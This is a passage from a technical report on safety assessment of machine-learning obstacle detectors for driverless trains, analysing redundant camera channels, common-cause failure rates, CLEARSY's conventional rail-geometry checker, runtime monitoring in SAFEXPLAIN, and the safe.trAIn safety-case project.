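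Braband and Schäbe (2022) conclude from this kind of problem that testing or service experience can support a low level such as SIL 1, but that higher levels will usually need an analytical model of how the data arise. Railways already use such models for data transmission, where engineers calculate the probability that a corrupted message will pass its checks. Braband and Schäbe expect the same approach to be easier for sensor data governed by physical laws, and for methods whose structure people understand, such as support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. They also think it could proceed under the existing standards.

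The paper considers testing feasible where a supplier can collect data automatically, but warns that drawing repeatedly from the same recordings enlarges the sample without adding new information. Recombining parts of recordings can create new objects, if the supplier has good reason to believe the results are realistic. The normal distribution in the paper's first example is the kind of analytical model it calls for, and the logistic curve shows how much a slight error in the tail can matter. There is no accepted model for pictures of people on railway lines.

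*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses the Siemens points as its running example and tries to get more evidence from each labelled example. It defines the error probability as

λ = ∫ I(x) × Op(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies the input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x), the operational profile, describes how likely x is to be the next input. The mix of inputs is thus part of the definition, and a new timetable would visibly change Op. The method estimates the profile from operational data, measures how often the model errs on slightly altered copies of each example, and weights the results by the profile.

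Altered copies need no new labels if they are similar enough to the original. In the image collections examined in earlier research, the distance between pictures of different classes was several times the size of the alterations used in such tests. A picture with a few changed pixels can therefore be assumed to show the same thing, so one labelled picture yields many tests. These tests only cover images close to those already in the collection. Small changes to the pixels will never turn a standing adult into a crouching child, and if the collection contains no crouching children, the estimated profile gives them almost no weight.

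Braband and Schäbe suggest that developers can avoid the whole assessment for now by using the model only where its errors have no serious consequences, or by having a simple conventional system with the necessary SIL check its dangerous decisions. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published performance data that a single learned channel cannot meet the SIL 3 failure rate. They propose combining two independent channels, so that the combined error rate is the product of the two individual rates.

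## A redundant obstacle detector for driverless freight trains

Six unreliable detectors can be very reliable together if they do not all miss the same obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Bremen and the Technical University of Denmark, applied this idea to a GoA 4 freight train. They assume that a single detector misses 4 per cent of obstacles, and calculate that six of them, arranged in three pairs, would overlook an obstacle 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, against a target of 10⁻⁷. The safety of the design depends almost entirely on whether the detectors fail independently.

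### Six channels and four voters

The basic unit is a module with two channels. Each channel has its own camera and its own program, which determines whether there is an obstacle ahead and how far away it is. One program uses conventional, hand-written image processing and the other is a neural network, although two differently trained networks would also be acceptable. The channels have separate processors, power supplies and wiring, and do not communicate with each other.

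A voter compares the outputs of the two channels. It codes "no obstacle" as 0, "obstacle" as 1 and "degraded picture" as 2, and passes on the larger number, so one channel is enough to report an obstacle. If both channels detect an obstacle but give different distances, the voter passes on the shorter one. If the channels contradict each other for some time, the voter also reports a fault.

Three such modules feed a fourth voter, which lets the train continue only while all three indicate that the track is clear. Hardware faults aside, the train therefore fails to detect an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

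Conventional software decides how the train responds to a reported obstacle. In the architecture that Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska drew up before the calculation, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022), machine learning supplies information to the train protection software but never controls the brakes itself. A later version specifies that if the obstacle is far away, the train slows with its ordinary brakes to give the obstacle time to move, and stops if it stays. If the obstacle is too close for the ordinary brakes, the train uses its emergency brakes. The detector does not need to look for other trains, because the interlocking keeps them off the route.

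Gleirscher and colleagues limit the design to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds. But the model covers only obstacles within the detector's range. If that range is shorter than the braking distance, which is usually longer for a heavy freight train than for a passenger train, the train would still hit many obstacles even with a detector that performs perfectly in the model.

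The design's caution also makes false alarms more likely. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a longer report on the same design, uses an example processing speed of ten pictures per second. At that speed, six channels make 216,000 decisions an hour, and the train brakes if any one of them mistakenly reports an obstacle. To keep such stops to at most one in 100 hours, each channel could raise a false alarm only about once in 22 million pictures. A supplier would probably require several suspicious pictures in a row before braking, but this would delay real detections and change the calculation.

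### Testing for obstacles the network has never recognised

The assessment has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree that shows how a module could wrongly report a clear track.
2. Estimate from test pictures how often each channel misses an obstacle.
3. Test whether the two channels in a module reach their answers independently.
4. Calculate the failure probability of the module with a Markov model.
5. Combine three modules and calculate the hourly rate.

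The fault tree has two main branches. In one, the channels contradict each other and a faulty voter fails to notice. In the other, both channels fail at once, because of their cameras or because both programs miss the obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues rule out design errors in the voter, the wiring and the code by requiring SIL 4 development for them. This leaves random hardware faults and obstacles that a channel misses even though its software runs as written. The conventional channel can fail this way too, because flawless code can still implement a method that does not recognise a crouching person.

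For the second step, Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, because showing a channel many obstacle pictures and counting the misses would require enormous samples when error probabilities are very small. They cite an estimate of 10¹³ pictures for a probability of 10⁻¹². The coupon collector's problem asks how many random packets a collector must buy to complete a set. Here the packets are obstacle pictures drawn at random from a large database, and the set consists of the classes into which the network divides such pictures. Two pictures belong to the same class if a gradual change can turn one into the other without the network's answer switching from "obstacle" to "no obstacle".

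If class i makes up a share pᵢ of the obstacle pictures, the expected number of pictures needed to see every class at least once is:

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

The formula is easier to understand if we imagine the pictures arriving at random, on average one per minute. Then 1 − e^(−pᵢx) is the probability that class i has appeared within x minutes, and the product is the probability that all classes have.

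Suppose a network has three classes, which make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the pictures. It takes 11 pictures on average to see all three, and 29 pictures will include all three with 95 per cent probability. Now suppose a fourth kind of obstacle, such as shopping trolleys, makes up 1 per cent of the pictures, and the network always takes it for clear track. If the tester reduces the other three shares slightly to make room for it, the average rises to about 101 pictures and the number needed for 95 per cent probability rises to about 300. If the tester draws 300 pictures and the network recognises an obstacle in each, there is 95 per cent confidence that no overlooked class makes up 1 per cent or more.

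When one class is much rarer than the others, the number of pictures needed for the test is about three divided by that class's share. This is the 3 / λ rule for failure-free testing, with pictures in place of hours. Ruling out a class with a share of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pictures. The division into classes may show which parts of the network the tests have exercised, but it does not reduce the number of pictures needed to find a rare miss.

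The test also fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. It succeeds only if no overlooked class turns up, but a network that misses 4 per cent of obstacles would on average miss one within the first 25 pictures. Gleirscher and colleagues tell developers to retrain if a substantial number of pictures fit no class, but don't say how many that is. For a channel that only has to achieve a 4 per cent error rate, the counting method they reject is good enough. With 5,000 independent pictures, a tester could estimate that rate to within about half a percentage point.

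Peleska and colleagues revised the test to handle imperfect networks. They wrote their report for a project led by Airbus, but used freight trains as the example because the specifications and data for automatic taxiing, take-off and landing were still insufficient. They now calculate the classes from the layers of the trained network and include classes of pictures that the network gets wrong. For example, one class might contain pictures of people that the network recognises correctly, another people it overlooks, and a third people it takes for cars. Random sampling then gives the share of obstacles that the network overlooks. To get a conservative error estimate, they add the probability of drawing a picture from a class nobody has found yet, assuming that the network misses every obstacle in such a class.

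Both versions depend on the database. Drawing more pictures cannot produce a kind of obstacle that nobody photographed. As in any statistical test, the pictures must also be independent of each other and match the mix on the line. A collection recorded mostly at level crossings would give too little weight to anything that happens between them.

### What the test of independence can show

For the third step, Gleirscher and colleagues use a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with those expected if two variables were independent. They test the reasons for the channels' answers, not the errors. An existing algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each answer. They mark these pixels with 1 and the rest with 0, which gives one map per channel for each picture, and test whether the two channels' maps are statistically independent. If the maps are dependent, the developers retrain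 the network with different data or change its structure. If the maps are independent, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are independent too and multiply their error probabilities.

Peleska and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vehicle standing on the track. One channel might recognise it by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, so a problem that hides the wheels may not hide the grille.

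However, two channels that succeed for different reasons can still fail for the same one. A channel with a 4 per cent error rate detects the obstacle in 96 per cent of the test pictures, so most of the maps come from successful detections. At dusk the wheels and the grille are both too dark to see, so both channels miss the vehicle, even though their maps for daylight pictures have little in common.

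The test may also reject good channels. If a car is standing on one side of the picture, the essential pixels for both channels should be on that side, so the maps of two working detectors will tend to move together from picture to picture. Strictly independent maps would suggest that at least one channel was not responding to the car. A tester could correct for the obstacle's position, but would then have to decide how finely to divide the possible positions. There are also far more possible maps than test pictures, so the tester has to group the maps before counting them, and the result will depend on the grouping.

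A numerical example shows how much a shared condition can matter. Suppose that each channel misses 1 per cent of obstacles in good light and 31 per cent in poor light, and that one encounter in ten happens in poor light. Each channel then misses 4 per cent overall, as in the paper. Suppose also that the channels fail independently within each kind of light. Two channels both miss the obstacle in 0.97 per cent of encounters, six times the 0.16 per cent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. All six channels miss it about 9 times in 100,000. At the paper's rate of two encounters a day, that is 7 × 10⁻⁶ such misses per hour, more than 70 times the target.

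The more direct check is to count the pictures that both channels miss. In 10,000 obstacle pictures, independent channels with 4 per cent errors would share about 16 misses, whereas the channels in the example would share about 97. A chi-squared test on these counts would easily detect the difference, provided that the right proportion of the pictures were taken in poor light. But this test can only detect strong dependence. It can't show that dependence is small enough for six channels, because that depends on how often all six fail together, which in a good design would be too rare to see in 10,000 pictures.

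### From 4 per cent to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

A Markov model lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. In the fourth step, Gleirscher and colleagues use one to follow a single request through a module. Both cameras record a picture, both programs reach a decision, and the voter receives both results and votes. Each stage can go wrong with a certain probability. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end with a wrong result and no warning. The two channels' error probabilities remain variables, so a supplier can insert measured values later.

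If two channels each miss 4 per cent of obstacles, the calculated probability that the detector misses an obstacle is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or one in 625. Faults in the cameras and the voter are so much rarer than misses that they hardly affect this result. The 4 per cent is an assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues found no published evidence of error rates below 2 per cent for either kind of channel, and Peleska and colleagues report that railway experts considered the values in the model plausible.

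The published ranges are harder to reproduce. For channel errors between 2 and 10 per cent, the first paper gives a module failure probability of 0.0016 to 0.005, and the later report gives 0.0001 to 0.005. Multiplying the two channels' error probabilities gives 0.0004 to 0.01. The model also includes degraded pictures, which may explain part of the difference.

An hourly rate also requires an assumption about how often the detector has something to detect. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that an obstacle or a degraded picture occurs twice a day, or 2/24 times per hour. For a single module this gives:

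2/24 × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

The first paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ here, which does not follow from its own inputs, and the later report has the correct figure. The error does not affect the final result, because the fifth step starts from 0.0016. All three modules have to miss the same obstacle:

2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This rate is almost 300 times lower than the target and below the strict end of the SIL 4 range. If the channels fail independently, their individual quality hardly matters. Six independent channels that each missed one obstacle in ten would still achieve 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and meet the target.

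### One shared failure in a hundred

The chi-squared test applies to the two channels inside a module. For the three modules, Gleirscher and colleagues rely on different training and different image recognition software. Suppose this succeeds almost completely, but 1 per cent of a module's failures have a cause that also defeats the other two. The multiplication then no longer applies to that 1 per cent:

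2/24 × 0.0016 × 0.01 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is thirteen times the target. The table shows how the result depends on the share of common-cause failures.

| Share of a module's failures that also defeat the other two | Missed obstacles per hour | SIL band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Better than SIL 4 requires |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 1 in 1,300 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Boundary of SIL 3 and SIL 2 |
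| 1 in 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity |
| All | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity |

To meet the target, no more than about one module failure in 1,300 may be shared. Improving the channels helps only slowly. If 1 per cent of module failures were shared, each channel could miss no more than 1.1 per cent of obstacles, roughly half the lowest error rate that Gleirscher and colleagues considered realistic.

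Testing cannot establish such a small share. If 1 per cent of module failures are shared, all three modules fail together in about one obstacle picture in 62,500, and a tester would need about 190,000 independent pictures for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. Testing the complete system would avoid the question of independence, but at two encounters a day the system may miss no more than 1.2 obstacles in a million. By the 3 / λ rule, showing this takes 2.5 million independent encounters without a miss, or almost 48 years at one staged encounter every ten minutes.

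The rate of two encounters a day may be too pessimistic. The Serbian drivers reported 743 collisions and near misses of all kinds in roughly 1.5 million hours, or one in 2,000 hours. At that rate a 1 per cent share gives 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well within the target, and even the example with poor light comes to about 4 × 10⁻⁸. But the drivers reported only events they considered dangerous, while the hazard in the paper includes every obstacle the detector fails to report, even one that would have moved away in time. The design may therefore have a large margin or none, depending partly on which misses count as dangerous, which is unsettled.

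The design also compares well with drivers. With a 1 per cent share it would miss about one obstacle in 62,000, while RARA's range for drivers is one in 340 to one in 120 when obstacles are clearly recognisable. On these assumptions even a single module, missing one in 625, would outperform a driver. A railway that required only human performance could therefore use one module instead of three.

### Fog, darkness and shared training pictures

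Gleirscher and colleagues recognise bad weather as a common cause of failure in both channels and expect the cameras to detect it. In thick fog, successive pictures look identical and show no shapes, and in a snowstorm or sandstorm they resemble white noise. At least one of the two channels should detect this and report a fault, and the train then makes an emergency stop. A person can then control the train remotely, or a driver has to reach it and take over. A freight line in a foggy valley might need many drivers to take over stopped trains.

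Thin fog is more dangerous because the picture still looks usable. The rails and sleepers near the train are visible and change from frame to frame, so neither channel reports a fault, but a person 200 metres away has disappeared. All six channels then report that the track is clear. Haxthausen and colleagues list similar problems, including a low sun in line with the rails that saturates the sensor and a spot on the lens that hides an obstacle. Unlike a spot, which affects one camera, the sun affects all six.

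Darkness is a predictable, daily common cause of failure. The architecture of Haxthausen and colleagues is meant to work by day and night and in any weather, and many freight trains run at night. A 4 per cent error rate measured mostly in daylight would therefore be weak evidence of the error rate at night.

Programs that have nothing else in common can all miss an unusual obstacle. A dark tarpaulin lying flat between the rails has no wheels, face or upright outline, so a neural network may never have learned it and a hand-written program may have no rule for it. The hand-written programs may also share a weakness, because they typically find the rails before looking for objects between them. If snow covers the rails, all three could fail to find the track at the same time.

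The neural networks may have the same gaps because of their training data. Developers can train each on different pictures, as the design requires, but railway pictures are scarce and different teams will often use the same public collections. Three networks could be trained on separate thirds of the Görlitz pictures, yet none would have been trained on a person at night or walking towards the train. Their developers might also follow the same instructions for marking obstacles, and if those instructions exclude anything smaller than a football, all three networks will learn to ignore it.

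Sensors that work on different physical principles would address many of these problems. Radar does not need daylight and is much less sensitive to fog, and an infrared camera can pick up body heat in the dark. Gleirscher and colleagues calculate that cameras alone are enough, and treat other sensors as a way to reduce the hazard rate further. A year earlier, Haxthausen and colleagues wrote that no available technology was precise and reliable enough to use alone and that a detector had to combine several. The earlier advice is the better basis for a real train, because radar and cameras share fewer causes of failure than six cameras do. They will still share some, such as an obstacle hidden behind a curve.

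### EN 50129 and the turn to ANSI/UL 4600

Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a safeguard only against random hardware faults. A trained network's misses are systematic failures, so multiplying their probabilities has no basis in the standard. Nevertheless, the paper's fifth step uses a rule from EN 50129 to conclude that the design does not have to detect three simultaneous faults, because one module fails less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour and the voter detects any disagreement at once. An assessor could also object to applying this rule to misses, since it belongs to the same framework for hardware faults.

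They conclude that nobody can certify the detector under the European railway standards alone, and turn to ANSI/UL 4600, the American safety-case standard. Its examples and checklists come mostly from road vehicles, but it also covers other autonomous systems, with revised checklists if necessary. It is useful here mainly because a safety case may include the systematic failures that remain in an imperfectly trained network, with an argument about their probability.

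ANSI/UL 4600 defines safety for the whole vehicle. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises the definition as an acceptable remaining risk, with the safety case setting out what is acceptable. The standard also strongly recommends adding up all of a vehicle's risks, so the total for a freight train would include missed obstacles along with misread signals and position errors. The standard has no equivalent of the SIL table, so the 10⁻⁷ in the calculation still has to come from railway research.

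Haxthausen and colleagues had already applied the standard to their architecture in a thought experiment. They listed the hazards of removing the driver, described the ODD, and examined each link in the chain from the sensors to the brakes. They found that the existing railway standards could cover everything except the programs that interpret the pictures. For these, a supplier would need a sufficiently large and unbiased set of test pictures covering the whole ODD. The later report adds a requirement for evidence that a network finds the right answer for the right reason, and that small changes to a picture do not alter its answer. It also maintains that a railway ODD is complete because the interlocking only sends trains over permitted track, but the interlocking does not control what is lying on that track.

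The thought experiment's result was favourable for freight trains, metros and trams, but not for high-speed passenger trains. It assumed that two different perception programs are independent "provided that both are free of systematic errors". A network that misses one obstacle in 25 does not meet that condition. The 2023 calculation replaces the condition with a statistical test, which is an improvement in principle, but the test does not examine the errors.

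Gleirscher and colleagues describe the detector as "already certifiable today" for slow freight trains. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), which also aims to help with verification under ANSI/UL 4600, describes full certification of autonomous trains under that standard as not yet achievable. The claims differ partly because Gleirscher and colleagues mean a design supported by calculations, and nobody has submitted a finished product to an assessor. In Europe, the supplier would also have to justify the use of machine learning under EN 50716, and the assessor could reject an ANSI/UL 4600 safety case as that justification. An assessor who knew the table of common causes would probably first ask how the supplier had shown that fewer than one in 1,300 module failures is shared.

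## Checking a model's output with conventional software

Confidence in the redundant detector for freight trains depends on its developers' estimate of how often the channels fail together, which is very hard to measure. Another design avoids this problem by using the model only to propose an answer. A conventional program with the SIL of the whole function then tests the answer and accepts or rejects it. Braband and Schäbe recommended this design for a model's dangerous decisions.

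### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. A wrong pair fails the check no matter who proposed it or how. A neural network's output can be checked in the same way only if it includes something that a program can test, which "track clear" alone does not. The checking program also needs direct access to the raw input, because otherwise it could only compare the model's answer with the model's description of the scene.

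Using a separate monitor to check a system is older than machine learning. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes monitors that engineers first designed for aircraft hardware and later adapted to software. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) cites a railway example, the Elektra electronic interlocking, in which a second program called a "safety bag" tests the main program's commands against safety rules. The safety filter on a learned speed controller is a simple case because it only compares numbers, while checking what a camera shows is harder.

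### CLEARSY's track checker

CLEARSY, a French developer of safety software, tried the approach on free-track detection, in a study for the International Union of Railways, UIC. A short web article, CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), gives the principle. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a UIC conference presentation, explains the steps:

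1. A neural network receives a picture from one camera and marks the path of the track in it.
2. The checker examines the picture from a second camera, but only along the lines the network has marked, and tests whether there are rails on both sides of the path.
3. It tests whether the lines could be the rails of a real track. They must be 1,435 mm apart and parallel, even in a curve, and must not turn or climb more sharply than a railway line can.
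4. It calculates how far away the verified path ends and gives the train that distance as free track. If there is no valid path, the distance is zero.

The second camera also guards against equipment faults, because the lines match both pictures only if both cameras work and point in the right direction.

The geometry in steps 3 and 4 comes from the pinhole model of a camera. If the focal length is f pixels, two rails a distance G apart appear w pixels apart at a distance Z:

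w = f × G / Z

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the rails are about 29 pixels apart at 100 metres and 3.8 pixels apart at 760 metres, the stopping distance from 120 km/h. The formula also gives Z from a measured w, so to test the spacing the checker needs a second clue to the distance, such as how far below the horizon the rails appear. If the camera is 2.5 metres above level track, rails 50 rows below the horizon should be 29 pixels apart. The edges of a road 3 metres wide would be 60 pixels apart at that row, so the checker would reject them. Slopes make the test less strict, because a gradient of 2 per cent moves the track up or down by 40 rows and the checker has to accept the whole range.

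Henon's central safety requirement is that the reported distance must always be shorter than the real free distance. At long range this requires a large margin. If the checker measured rails 760 metres away as one pixel too close together, it would report about 1,030 metres. To be safe against that error, it would have to report only about 600 metres. Henon acknowledges that distance accuracy is poor because the cameras have no zoom.

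To prove the requirement, CLEARSY breaks it into smaller claims:

- A path that passes the checks really is free track.
- The formulas for the distance are correct.
- The program implements them without errors.
- The computer executes the program correctly.

Railway suppliers have established ways to support the claims about formulas, code and hardware. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes how CLEARSY developed the checker with the B method and ran it on a safety-grade computer. In the B method, engineers write a specification in mathematical logic and prove that the program satisfies it. None of the claims is about the neural network, which was trained on only 650 images from a train simulator game and was about 90 per cent accurate. If the network proposes a wrong path, the checks should reject it, delaying the train without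 endangering it.

Lecomte calls the work ongoing and does not address full certification. Henon stresses that it is a proof of concept, not a product. CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) announced that UIC would soon publish the method and a recommendation.

### When correct rails prove a free track

The B method cannot prove that a path which passes the checks is free track, because that is a claim about the world. Henon supports the claim by arguing that only an actual free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart in front of the train. He is nearly right that anything with this appearance must be track, but wrong that the track must be free.

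A tree trunk 40 centimetres thick lying across both rails 150 metres ahead would hide the rails in about five rows of the picture. Even if the network draws its lines through the trunk, the checker finds no rail edges in those rows, so it shortens the path or rejects it. The checker does not need to identify the obstacle, so a sofa or an overturned lorry would have the same effect. At 760 metres the trunk covers only about one row, so a real system would need a longer lens.

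Suppose that a person 1.7 metres tall and 45 centimetres wide stands midway between the rails, 100 metres ahead of a camera mounted above the middle of the track. In the image, the rails draw closer together with distance and would disappear behind the person's body at about 319 metres. But the camera can see the ground over the person's head from about 313 metres, so the body hides no part of either rail. The checker finds two unbroken rails with the right spacing and reports the track behind the person as free. The train hits the person even though the program has no bug and the proof is valid. Moving the camera half a metre to one side would only move the blind spot, because someone standing about a third of a metre towards that side would hide neither rail.

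Europe's Rail's *D5.2* (2025) lists flooding, broken or buckled rails, damage to overhead wires and fire on an embankment among the things an automated train should detect. The table applies the same geometry, at a distance of 100 metres, to some of these and to other hazards.

| Hazard | What the camera sees of the rails | Checker's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry across both rails | A gap | Free only as far as the lorry |
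| Flood water above the rails | No rails | Free only as far as the water |
| Track buckled sideways by 30 cm | A kink of about six pixels | Rejected, if the limit on turns is tight enough |
| Rail broken, with a gap of 5 cm | Nothing unusual, since the gap is much smaller than a pixel | Free |
| Person between the rails or about to step over one | Both rails intact | Free |
| Tree leaning over the line at the height of the cab | Both rails intact | Free |
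| Damaged overhead wire that has not fallen onto the track | Both rails intact | Free |

The checker can also confirm the wrong track where a line divides, because both branches have correct geometry. If the network marks the left branch and the points lead to the right, the checker confirms a free track that the train will not use. Henon mentions that multiple tracks need extra care but does not explain the solution. The checker would probably need the route from the interlocking.

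CLEARSY could extend the checks to the ground between and beside the rails by rejecting any picture in which something interrupts the regular pattern of the sleepers. But weeds, snow, shadows and rubbish also interrupt it, and a checker that told them apart from a person would have to recognise people, the task for which developers turned to machine learning. Checking a fixed location is easier. For a light rail shuttle called Ecotrain, CLEARSY (2026) has developed a radar that scans a section of track, compares it with a reference radar image and sends approaching trains a status of free or occupied. This system has no model output to check. Doing the same from a moving train would require a reference image for every stretch of line, updated as the vegetation grows.

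A laser scanner can provide better evidence that the track is clear, because a beam that returns from the ballast at the expected distance has hit nothing on the way. If neighbouring beams hit the ground less than 30 centimetres apart, no object wider than that can stand between them. A simple program can check this if it knows the height of the ground. At 200 metres, the check requires beams less than 0.09 degrees apart.

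### What a rejection costs

CLEARSY's checker fails safely because the network can only request permission for the train to continue, and the train loses that permission when the checker rejects a path. A checker that rejects warnings is dangerous, as an experiment at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf shows. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to find shunting signals in camera images. A checker cut out each signal the network had found and used conventional image processing to test it for the expected shapes. A "safety shield" also used the signals' known positions to stop the train if the network detected none there. The team simulated 500 runs through a small yard for each combination, using images from real video.

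| Set-up | Average distance covered (model units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no checker | 6.4 | 100% |
| No shield, checker on all signals | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Shield, no checker | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Shield, checker on all signals except stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |
| Shield, checker on all signals | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The train without either safeguard stopped almost immediately for a stop signal that did not exist, so it was perfectly safe. The checker removed every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones and made the shielded train less safe. In some runs, the network correctly detected a signal giving permission to proceed, which satisfied the shield. When the signal changed to stop, the network detected the change, but the checker rejected the detection and the train passed the signal.

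When the team exempted stop signals from checking, the result was about the same as with no checker, and 500 runs are too few to distinguish 80.4 from 82.8 per cent. The checker could not help when the network missed a signal, because there was no output to check. The percentages do not predict accidents in service, because signals changed far more often than in a real yard and the network was weak.

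The same danger arises when engineers try to reduce false alarms. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes shunting yard trials in which a learned detector typically recognised people at 50 to 70 metres. Its false alarms came mostly from people behind the platform safety line and trains on the next track in curves. A verified rail path would let a conventional program discard these alarms, because the people and trains that cause them are outside the space the train will occupy. But the program must discard only false alarms. If it places the path half a metre too far from the platform, it will also discard the alarm for a passenger leaning over the edge.

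Checking only permissions avoids this but can delay trains. Henon gives no rate of wrongly rejected paths, but snow, low sun, and level crossings where the rails lie flush with the road would cause them, and they would recur at the same places. Curves are a bigger obstacle. If trees or a cutting limit the view to 300 metres, a train that may run only as far as it detects free track has to slow to about 73 km/h, on the braking assumptions used for the drivers' eyesight. A driver takes the same curve at 120 km/h because the signals give permission. To match that speed, the train would need a map of how far the rails should be visible from each point on the line, so that it brakes only when it detects less than that. The map would need the same SIL as the checker, and the train would face the same risk beyond the curve as a driver does.

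### SAFEXPLAIN's railway case

The EU project SAFEXPLAIN, which ran from October 2022 to September 2025, started from the opposite position. It aimed for the machine learning software to inherit the safety requirements and meet them, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. The partners designed architectures for models that only add safety-related information, models that take part in managing safety, and models that perform the safety function.

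*Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (AI-on-Demand Platform, 2023) describes the railway case, led by the Basque research centre Ikerlan. Deep learning and conventional safety software work together to find people and obstacles on the track and in the train doors and to estimate their positions. Explanations of the model's outputs are used for diagnosis, which could reveal a detector that reacts to the wrong part of the image.

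The project's common demonstrator, as insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes it, has separate blocks for inference (running the model), supervision and diagnostics, and the model influences the decision without making it alone. The supervision looks for reasons to distrust a prediction:

- The input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears in front of a model that knows only people.
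- The model is unreliable even on familiar input.
- The picture contains too little information, as when two objects overlap.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts such monitors into three types: those that check whether the system is inside its ODD, whether an input resembles the training data, and whether the model is behaving normally. All three assess the circumstances of an answer, whereas CLEARSY's checker assesses the answer itself. A network may miss a person in a dark coat at dusk even if the person is within the ODD, looks much like the training pictures and triggers no unusual behaviour in the network. Supervision makes such misses rarer but cannot rule them out. However, SAFEXPLAIN's approach at least addresses the problem of detecting a person between the rails.

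The results that SAFEXPLAIN's partners describe in detail are from the space sector. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports a live demonstration of a spacecraft approaching a satellite, using an architecture called Safety Pattern 2 that combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. The team injected sensor noise, delayed images and disturbances to the model, and the diagnostics detected all of them. The engineers chose these faults themselves, so the test provides little evidence about unforeseen errors.

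Ikerlan simulated the railway case's inputs and outputs to avoid buying equipment. The partners had ported all three cases to the target computer by March 2024, and exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (September 2025) set out test scenarios for each. None of the deliverables and papers listed in CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* has railway results in its title. insideHPC gives the railway case a different purpose, detecting anomalies in signalling or on-board diagnostics. SAFEXPLAIN therefore gives a supplier of obstacle detection an architecture but no miss rate for a safety case.

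### What is left for the model

If the checker covers the whole function, the model has no safety role. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) draws this conclusion for cars, where a learned component behind a safety monitor needs only ordinary quality management. The railway equivalent is Basic Integrity, which also applies to a learned speed controller under ATP. CLEARSY's network then helps only by finding the path, which keeps the checker short and easier to prove. A hand-written program that found the rails could replace it without changing the safety argument.

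If the checker covers only part of the function, the safety of the rest depends on the model. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), also about cars, treats a monitor as a source of diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that it detects. Suppose a learned detector misses 4 per cent of people, as Gleirscher and colleagues assumed for one channel, and the tolerable rate is one miss in 2,000. The monitor must then catch 79 of every 80 people the detector misses. A rail geometry check catches only those who hide a rail, which is far too few.

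The check is much stronger against objects that cover the rails, such as lorries and fallen trunks. A supplier could split obstacle detection according to the EU's two targets, using a SIL 4 checker with suitable lenses for heavy obstacles and a learned detector for people. The supplier would still have to support the detector's miss rate with tests.

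## safe.trAIn: a safety case for a driverless regional train

A rail geometry check cannot detect a person standing between the rails, so a supplier who uses a learned detector for that task has to give the assessor other reasons to trust it. The German research project safe.trAIn spent more than three years working out what those reasons could be for a driverless regional train, and organised them into a safety case.

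### Partners, tasks and target

The German economics ministry funded the project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens led sixteen partners, including Siemens Mobility, three of the TÜV technical inspection companies, the research organisation Fraunhofer, universities in Düsseldorf and Magdeburg, several software firms, and the standards bodies DIN and VDE, but no train operator took part.

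The long-term aim of safe.trAIn was GoA 3 and GoA 4 operation on ordinary regional lines. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, gives a more modest goal for the project itself. The partners would develop the technology to a prototype at most, and they would show how to build a safety case but not prove every property that a real one needs.

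The safe.trAIn team began with detecting people on the track because the car industry could supply data and experience. They assumed ideal conditions at first so that they could join all their work into one chain early. In the second half of the project, they added large objects that could injure passengers, after first defining what counts as large.

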